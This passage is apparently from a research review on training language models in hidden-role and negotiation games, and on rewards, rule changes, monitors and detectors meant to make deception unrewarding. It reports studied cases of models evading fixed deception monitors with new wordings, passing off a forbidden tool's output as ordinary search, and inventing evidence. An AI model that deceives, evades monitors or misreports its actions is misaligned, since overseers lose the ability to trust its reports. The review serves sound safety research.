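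### Predicting the next player's reply

*The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) replaces the survey with a model's prediction of what the next player would say. It borrows from economics the idea of Stackelberg competition, in which a leader moves first and a follower reacts. Here the current speaker is the leader and the next speaker is the follower.

A large language model first drafts the speaker's message. It also writes three replies that the speaker would like to hear from the next player and three that it wouldn't. A second, smaller model called the Refiner rewrites the draft in eight ways. A frozen copy of Qwen2.5-72B then estimates how likely each of the six replies would be after each version, given the next player's true role. Each version's reward is

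sum of log P(desired replies) − sum of log P(undesired replies)

Training makes the higher-scoring versions more likely. The formula has no term for whether the message is true, or for who wins.

Suppose a werewolf named Boris speaks just before Clara. He hopes she will say "I agree, let's vote for Dora" and fears she will say "Boris is the one I suspect." In a simplified case with only one reply of each kind, a cautious message that gives these replies probabilities of 2% and 1% earns a reward of ln(2), or 0.69. A bolder message that gives them probabilities of 8% and 0.5% earns ln(16), or 2.77, which is four times as high. The reward doesn't depend on whether the message contains a sharp observation or an invented one.

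Zhang, Ye and colleagues tested the Refiner on whole teams, with 50 games for each entry in the table. The opponents used the same underlying agent without the Refiner.

| Team | No Refiner | Trained on desired replies only | Trained on undesired replies only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, village | 18% | 46% | 18% | 52% |
| Werewolf, werewolves | 80% | 82% | 80% | 88% |
| Avalon, good | 72% | 74% | 72% | 72% |
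| Avalon, evil | 16% | 42% | 20% | 50% |
| One Night Werewolf, village | 56% | 70% | 54% | 76% |
| One Night Werewolf, werewolves | 40% | 50% | 40% | 46% |

Only three of the gains from the full reward are clearly larger than chance would produce in so few games: the village's in both versions of Werewolf and the evil side's in Avalon. Persuasion training therefore helped the side that benefits from the truth at least as often as the side that has to deceive. The werewolves already won 80% of their games, so they had little room to improve.

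Penalising undesired replies did not help on its own. This may be because the reward depends on ratios, so making a very unlikely reply ten times less likely earns as much as doing the same to a reply that had a real chance of occurring.

In a larger test with mixed teams, adding the Refiner to the agent that Xu and colleagues built from clusters of statements raised its win rate from 72.8% to 84.2% as a werewolf, but only from 24.9% to 29.1% as a villager. The evidence from games with people is weaker. Sixteen volunteers each played five games against six programs. The refined agent received 0.39 votes per game from them, compared with 0.54 without the Refiner, and won 44.1% of its games instead of 41.3%. These figures combine games as a werewolf and as a villager, so a low number of votes could mean that people misjudged a werewolf or correctly trusted a villager.

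Training also made the messages longer. Zhang, Ye and colleagues attribute this to the model adding rhetorical detail to raise its reward, and they suggest a length penalty. The penalty wouldn't make up for the reward's lack of a term for truth, because a shorter message could mislead just as well.

### Rewards for reading other players

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, whose models learned unreliably from wins alone, also trained reading and influence separately. For reading, a model sees part of a game and names each player's side or the set of werewolves, and the program compares the answer with the real roles. No other player sees the answer, so this reward gives the model no reason to deceive anyone.

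In Avalon, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at naming players' sides rose from about 0.55 to 0.78. Three other models started between 0.58 and 0.65 and rose to about 0.70. The paper doesn't give a baseline for these figures, but a model that called every player good would score between 0.57 and 0.67, because that is the share of good players in Avalon, depending on the number of players. The three other models finished only slightly above this range, while Qwen2.5-7B finished well above it.

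Qwen2.5-7B improved most when it had more evidence, which is a better sign of learning. Its accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.71 at the first mission and from 0.41 to 0.80 at the third. In Werewolf, its score for identifying the werewolves improved in all four repeated runs, by 14.8 to 35.7 points.

The preprint describes a fifth Avalon curve, for DeepSeek-7B, as a placeholder until a stable run finishes. In early runs, the model got better at finding evil players while getting worse at recognising good ones, or the reverse. The researchers therefore switched to rewarding plain accuracy. This may produce a smoother curve, but a model can also score well on plain accuracy by calling everyone good.

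### Rewards for moving votes

For influence, the researchers trained a model to play the Minion in One Night Werewolf. The Minion knows who the Werewolf is and wins with the werewolf team. It chooses a player it knows isn't the Werewolf and earns a reward when the others mistakenly vote for that player instead of the Werewolf.

DeepSeek-7B improved most. The share of votes that went to its chosen target rose by 28.7 percentage points, and its team's win rate rose by 48 points. On this vote measure, Qwen2.5-7B gained 11.8 points and the other three models gained between 2.1 and 5.8.

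Part of these gains could come from predicting the vote instead of persuading players. If most of the table already suspects Dora, a Minion that names Dora scores well without changing a vote. The researchers let the Minion choose its target because an assigned one might be implausible, but this also lets it learn to pick the player who is about to lose anyway.

Their Avalon test gives much stronger evidence of influence because it compares votes before and after a message. The other players vote on a proposed team, hear one message from the trained model and then vote again. The reward depends on whether the final result matches the model's aim and on how many votes moved towards it. Across five models, the share of votes with the intended result rose by 10.6 to 21.3 points, and more of the other players switched to the model's side. The test doesn't show whether the message was honest.

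### Training a whole side on both

The researchers then combined the two rewards and trained every player on one side together:

reward = a × reading + b × influence + c × other useful events − penalties

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each part of the reward counts, and winning isn't one of the parts. The penalties are for unreadable replies and for revealing secret team information in public. The second penalty discourages a werewolf from being honest, since a confession would reveal its partner.

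In six-player Werewolf, the win rate against fixed opponents rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. In the nine-player game it rose from about 10% to at least 95%, and in Avalon from near zero to between 65% and 75%. These results contrast sharply with Zhang, Zhai and colleagues' own earlier runs, which rewarded only wins, but those runs also trained only one player, so the reward isn't the only difference. Using a different training method, He and colleagues got large gains from rewarding game results alone, which suggests that belief rewards aren't the only way to train strong players.

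The researchers present the win rate as a separate check because they didn't reward it. But the "other useful events" they did reward include exiling an opponent, and a village wins once it has exiled every werewolf. A run without the reward for those events would show how far reading and influence alone can raise the win rate.

The nine-player village also played 100 games against each of nine different models as werewolves, winning between 72% and 96% of them. Other players voted the way a trained villager intended 58% to 73% of the time. Most of those players were copies of the same model, so this rate may come more from the team learning to vote together than from an ability to persuade strangers.

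An experiment that changed only the prompts shows the reason for using both parts. Without extra instructions, villagers played by Qwen3-4B won 21% of their Werewolf games. Persuasion hurts the village when a villager suspects the wrong player, and asking each player to plan how to influence the others lowered the win rate to 12%. Asking them to track hidden roles as well raised it to 34%.

The paper also reports that raters who didn't know which model had played gave the trained village's games an average of 2.52 out of 5, up from 1.43. It describes the raters as invited people, but one check excludes games where Qwen3.7-Plus played the werewolves because that model overlaps with the "scalable evaluator". A model may therefore have produced some of the scores.

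### The same reward on two sides

| Study | What the program measures | Majority side earns points for | Hidden side earns points for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Good players' estimates of a werewolf's role | Accurate statements and votes instead | Passing as a good role |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Crewmates' belief in the real impostor | Raising it | Lowering it |
| Zhang, Ye and colleagues | Likely replies from the next player | Replies it wants | Replies it wants |
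| Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (Werewolf) | Later votes | Votes against werewolves | Votes against villagers, or fewer against werewolves |

A villager who has seen something useful can usually earn an influence reward by sharing it. Suppose a Seer's true report raises one listener's suspicion of the real werewolf from 0.3 to 0.8, which earns the Seer 0.5. The werewolf replies that the Seer is lying, and the suspicion falls to 0.5, which earns the werewolf 0.3. The program measures the same suspicion both times, but the werewolf needed a falsehood or a distraction to lower it.

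One model can also learn both lessons. Sarkar and colleagues train crewmates and impostors separately, as opponents, so developers could keep the crewmates and discard the impostors. Zhang, Ye and colleagues train one Refiner per game on turns from every role, so it learns to argue for whatever its current role requires. To remove what it learned as a werewolf, developers would have to retrain it without the werewolf turns.

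### Whether a reward can require honest influence

Sarkar and colleagues call training for truthfulness an important next step, and Zhang, Zhai and colleagues warn that a persuasion reward may increase influence without making anyone's beliefs more accurate. The game engine stores every player's role, but checking players' conclusions against those roles isn't enough to reward truthfulness. The crewmates who invented evidence were right about the impostor, so a program that checked only their conclusion would have counted them as truthful.

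The program would also have to compare each message with what the speaker knew. Suppose a crewmate rightly suspects Green but didn't see the murder. An honest account of where Green was raises a listener's belief that Green is guilty by 0.3, while "I saw Green do it" raises it by 0.6. The program could give no reward for a message that contradicts the speaker's log. If it catches 80% of such lies, the invented sighting earns 0.12 on average, compared with 0.3 for the honest account. Honesty earns a higher average reward as long as the program catches more than half of these lies.

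That level of accuracy is realistic for claims about places, which the program that Yuan and colleagues used almost always judged correctly. A claim such as "I suspect Green" is harder to check because it is about the speaker's own opinion. The surveys partly solve this, since they already record how likely each crewmate thinks it is that Green is the impostor. A model might learn to give survey answers that match its lies, but the listening loss would push those answers back towards the truth.

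Checking whether statements are true doesn't stop a player from misleading with true ones. To discourage that, the program could ask listeners about more than the impostor's identity. For example, it could also ask how likely it is that the speaker saw the murder, and reward any movement towards the truth on either question.

| Message | Belief in the real impostor | Belief that the speaker saw the murder | Reward for the first question | Reward for both |
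|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest account | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Invented sighting | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.7 | +0.6 | 0 |

The lie earns more reward when the program asks only about the impostor, but none when it asks both questions. A speaker who only hinted at having seen the murder would also lose points, even if every word was true. Players could still mislead each other about anything the survey leaves out, so the designers would need questions that cover the usual kinds of false evidence.

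A reward for mostly honest influence therefore looks feasible for crewmates and villagers. The same formula would reward an impostor for confessing, because that is the fastest way to make the crewmates' beliefs more accurate. Developers could instead keep the impostor's reward for lowering suspicion and add a penalty for false statements, but the impostor would still earn points whenever the crewmates' beliefs became less accurate.

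## Rules and rewards that pay less for deception

Adjusting an impostor's rewards has a limited effect as long as the win condition rewards deception. Researchers have therefore tried changing the win condition and how other players treat someone who breaks a promise.

### Points for disarming

Players of standard Diplomacy compete for a fixed total, so they can't all do better by cooperating. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues replaced the solo win with points that players earn by keeping few units. Each winter, a player receives

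welfare points = supply centres held − armies and fleets on the board

The game ends after a fixed number of years. Nobody wins, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible.

Suppose the seven powers divide the 34 centres peacefully in the first year, so that six of them have five centres each and Italy has four. The table follows one of the six over ten years. It also shows the share that player would get if the same final map counted as a draw in standard Diplomacy under sum-of-squares scoring.

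| Course of play | Standard share | Welfare points |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps one unit per centre | 15.1% | 0 |
| Everyone disbands after the first year | 15.1% | 50 |
| As above, but the player seizes two undefended centres in the last year | 28.2% | 50 |
| As above, but the player seizes them in the second year and nobody responds | 28.2% | 66 |

In standard Diplomacy, the last move is a good time to betray another player. Under this rule, a last-year raid gains nothing, because the attacker gives up two points for the two armies in the winter before the attack and earns only two from the captured centres afterwards. The rule therefore reduces the incentive to betray a disarmed neighbour, but an early raid is still well rewarded unless the victims rearm.

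Mukobi and colleagues prove that on a simplified board with at least six players, disarming in the first year can be an equilibrium if the other players retaliate against anyone who attacks. They don't prove this for the real map. Diplomacy players they consulted expected stabs near the end of the game to continue, though none had tried the new rules.

Models from 2023 were good at disarming but bad at retaliating. When one model played all seven powers, GPT-4 did best on a measure that multiplies the players' points, so one player's poor result lowers the whole score. Claude 2.0 also beat random play, but many other models didn't. Results were better in games with more rounds of messages. GPT-4 captured far fewer centres from other players under these rules than under the standard ones.

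The researchers then gave one seat to a program that cooperated until the others had disarmed, switched to a strategy trained for conquest, and disarmed again near the end to collect points. This program alone was able to exploit the other players. The model playing England still praised Germany for respecting its non-aggression pacts after Germany had captured one of England's home centres. The model playing Turkey concluded that it had maximised its points, although it had lost every centre.

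The low number of captures may reflect passivity more than skill at cooperating. Counting captures doesn't measure deception either, since a player can attack without having promised anything. The results are old, and each condition had only five games. The rule change is still useful, because it creates a game in which negotiating well can make everyone better off.

### Punishing broken agreements

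Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, kept Diplomacy's win condition and changed how the other players reacted to a betrayal. Their agents negotiated without language, by agreeing on formal contracts for the next turn, either to leave each other's territory alone or to carry out exact orders. An agent simulated what might happen under different contracts and looked for one that helped both sides.

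Agents that negotiated and always kept their contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate. But they were easy to exploit. A "deviator" signed contracts, assumed its partners would keep them, and then chose whatever orders suited it best. Deviators won two to three times as often as the agents that kept their contracts.

The researchers tested two defences. One kind of agent stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken a contract with it. The other, a sanctioning agent, spent the rest of the game choosing moves with the highest value of

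own chance of winning − the contract-breaker's chance of winning

Suppose a sanctioning agent can make a move that gives it and the agent that broke an agreement a 20% chance of winning each, or one that gives it 18% and the breaker 10%. It chooses the second, giving up 2 percentage points to lower the breaker's chance by 10. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won less often than the sanctioning agents.

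Kramár and colleagues then tuned a deviator to play against six sanctioning agents. It learned to wait until the immediate gain was large and its opponents were too weak to retaliate. With peace contracts, it kept 99.8% of its agreements, and in games where it broke one, it did so on average on turn 82 of about 101. It won 1.7% more often than a sanctioning agent with peace contracts, and 1.0% more often with contracts for exact orders. Because these differences are relative and each game has seven players, 1.7% is about a quarter of a percentage point. The researchers report at least 40,000 games for each setting. If the 1.7% figure comes from not many more than that, the true advantage could be zero.

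Punishment removed nearly all the gain from betrayal without any reward for honesty. However, punishing also hurts the punisher, so an agent that keeps learning may stop doing it. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was nearly stable but not completely, and they suggest that repeated games against the same opponents might help.

The agents could also recognise every breach with certainty, because the contracts were formal. Chatbots make promises in ordinary language, and when Wongkamjan and colleagues used an automatic detector to flag broken commitments, about half of the flags were false alarms. Sanctioning agents that relied on such a detector would often attack allies who had kept their word. A benchmark could let models sign formal contracts alongside free conversation, but loose agreements such as "let's work together against Austria" would remain unprotected.

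### Training only the majority side

In hidden-role games, the simplest option is to train a model only as a villager, crewmate or loyal servant. Training results also support this option, since only what He and colleagues' model learned on the majority side carried over to a new opponent. Its arguments as a majority player also became more concrete. The share of its speeches that called for a vote against a named player rose from 8% to 32%, and in Spyfall, a held-out game, the share citing specific evidence rose from 1% to 21%.

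The drawback is that such a model gets little practice at keeping secrets. In Chameleon, the rate at which the same model's citizens gave away the secret word as their clue rose from 5% to 20%, even though the model had trained on both sides. Playing for the majority doesn't guarantee honesty either. Merlin has to hide what he knows, and the crewmates that Sarkar and colleagues trained invented evidence against real impostors. Training villagers also requires opponents to play the werewolves, and if these are always the same frozen model, the villagers may learn only that model's habits.

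### Penalising false statements

A training program can also subtract points when a player's statement contradicts the game engine's records. The penalty must be large enough to offset what the player gains by lying. If a lie adds 50 percentage points to a werewolf's chance of winning, a win is worth 1 point and the program detects 80% of such lies, the penalty must exceed 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625 points.

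But this penalty does not cover true statements that mislead. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that some top Diplomacy players deliberately deceive without ever saying anything untrue, and a model could plausibly learn to do the same. The penalty would also apply to honest mistakes, which are common in these games, and could teach villagers to say less.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, test a penalty that covers more than false statements. A second model, the monitor, reads everything the first model did. To accuse it of deception, the monitor must quote the suspicious behaviour, quote evidence from the record, and explain the connection. A program checks that the quotations are real, and a third model, the verifier, judges whether the evidence supports the accusation. The first model then receives

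task reward − λ × verified deception

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The monitor earns points for accusations that hold up and loses points for false accusations or missed deception, so it keeps learning as the first model changes.

The researchers prove that, with a perfect verifier, deception stops being worthwhile if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. They add that any λ above 1 is enough when task rewards lie between 0 and 1. That threshold holds only if deception is always caught and gets the full penalty. In their tests, the verifier caught 76% to 91% of deceptions, depending on the model used. At 76%, λ would have to exceed about 1.3 to deter a deception worth a full point.

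In one of their tasks, a model plays a professional who has made a mistake or has a hidden motive, and a user asks about it. In another, the model answers questions by searching but also has access to a forbidden tool that supplies the answers. None of the tasks is a hidden-role game. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Deceptive in role-play | Used the forbidden tool | Correct without the tool |
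|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 0.9% | 27.6% |
| Task reward only | 76.7% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor, verdict only | 80.0% | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| Fixed monitor, must cite evidence | 22.4% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Monitor that also learns | 9.4% | 0.0% | 46.8% |

The fixed monitors caught simple deception early in training, but the model then began using wordings that got past them, and training reinforced those wordings. For example, it learned to admit a mistake while presenting a malicious act as an accident. Fixed monitoring also made Qwen3-4B more likely to use the forbidden tool and pass the result off as an ordinary search. The share of answers in which it did this rose from 7.4% to 24.0% with one monitor and to 48.5% with the other. This increase didn't occur with the larger Qwen3-8B.

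The strongest results concern the forbidden tool, whose use leaves a clear record. A werewolf's misleading emphasis would be much harder to prove. Such a penalty also has a more basic problem in Werewolf. If it worked on the hidden side, the werewolf could do little except stay silent and lose. The penalty makes more sense for villagers, whose side can win honestly.

### Scoring detection separately

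A benchmark can also test whether a model recognises deception without requiring it to deceive anyone. In WOLF, listeners judge each statement. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures how an accusation in Werewolf changes an observer's beliefs about both the accuser and the accused. This measurement could distinguish a model that weighs an accusation from one that believes whoever speaks.

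In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scripted 250 games of Avalon and trained a detector on 225 of them. Each game has three good players and two evil ones, with no Merlin or Assassin. A program chose the teams, votes and quest results, and language models wrote the dialogue from assigned tactics. The 37 tactics include half-truths and "truthful misdirection", so the detector's training data includes deception that contains no false statement. One good player, the Investigator, records how suspicious each of the others seems, what they may believe, and who is probably evil.

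The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to produce these records and then rewarded it for accuracy, partly by comparing its suspicions with the real roles. The best version named both evil players and no one else in 18 of the other 25 games, up from 12 before training. Claude Opus 5.5 also got 18, GPT-5.6 Sol got 16 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 14. Twenty-five games are too few to rank these models reliably, but a small trained detector seems at least competitive with much larger general models on this kind of dialogue.

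Games between people were harder. Over 82 rounds from 20 human games, the trained versions scored between 0.53 and 0.60 on a measure that penalises both missed evil players and false accusations, compared with 0.43 to 0.46 without training. Their final verdicts didn't improve consistently, though the best version from the scripted games named exactly the right pair in 7 of the 20 human games, up from 4.

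The scripts may explain part of the gap. The most skilled good players used only cooperative tactics, and the most skilled evil players used only opportunistic or adversarial ones. A detector can therefore learn how the scriptwriting models express each group of tactics, which won't help much with people. The title of *AVCORP* also mentions resistance to deception, but the experiments test only identification, and a model that correctly suspects someone might still do what they ask.

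### Cooperative games

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. They share one score, so a player who misleads a teammate lowers their own score too. Such a game can test whether a model tracks what others know and infers why they gave a particular hint.

Hanabi can't test how well a model judges whom to trust, because all players have the same goal. Mukobi and colleagues also point out that purely cooperative games leave out negotiation and commitment, which matter when players' interests only partly agree. A model could do very well at Hanabi and still be as easy to exploit as GPT-4 was after it disarmed.

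### The case for keeping deceptive roles

Removing every role that rewards deception would also remove a good way to study it, and remedies for deception can't be tested in a game where nobody has a reason to deceive. *Four Bridges* (2026) presents a game designed to bring out deception, and all the models tested in it deceived, at rates from 6% to 100%. When uninformed players knew that one player had extra information, but not which one, deception fell in six of eight models. The researchers also tested remedies in the game, and one steadily reduced deception by Qwen3.6-27B as they applied it more strongly.

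Detectors also need deceptive models to train against, and the failures of the fixed monitors suggest that a monitor trained only on old examples may miss the lies a newer model has learned to tell. However, the monitor may not have to be as capable as the model it watches. In experiments by Li, Liu and colleagues, a three-billion-parameter monitor kept deception by the larger Qwen3-8B at 5.6% in role-play, about as low as a monitor the same size as Qwen3-8B did.

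Developers can get examples of deception without rewarding their main model for deceiving. Existing models already deceive when a game gives them reason to, and Saad and colleagues got their examples by assigning tactics to language models. Cui and colleagues also point to collections of human games, including online Mafia conversations gathered for research on detecting deception. But scripted liars don't adapt, human players may lie differently from models, and Saad and colleagues warn that a model could learn to imitate the deceptive lines in their data.

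Developers who need a deceiver that adapts can train a separate model and never deploy it. The *Four Bridges* researchers speculate that habits of deception learned in training would appear wherever the incentives are similar. There is still little evidence of this, but using a separate deceiver avoids much of the risk, though it requires training and securing another model. Deceptive roles are therefore easier to justify in tests and in training opponents than in training a model that people will use.
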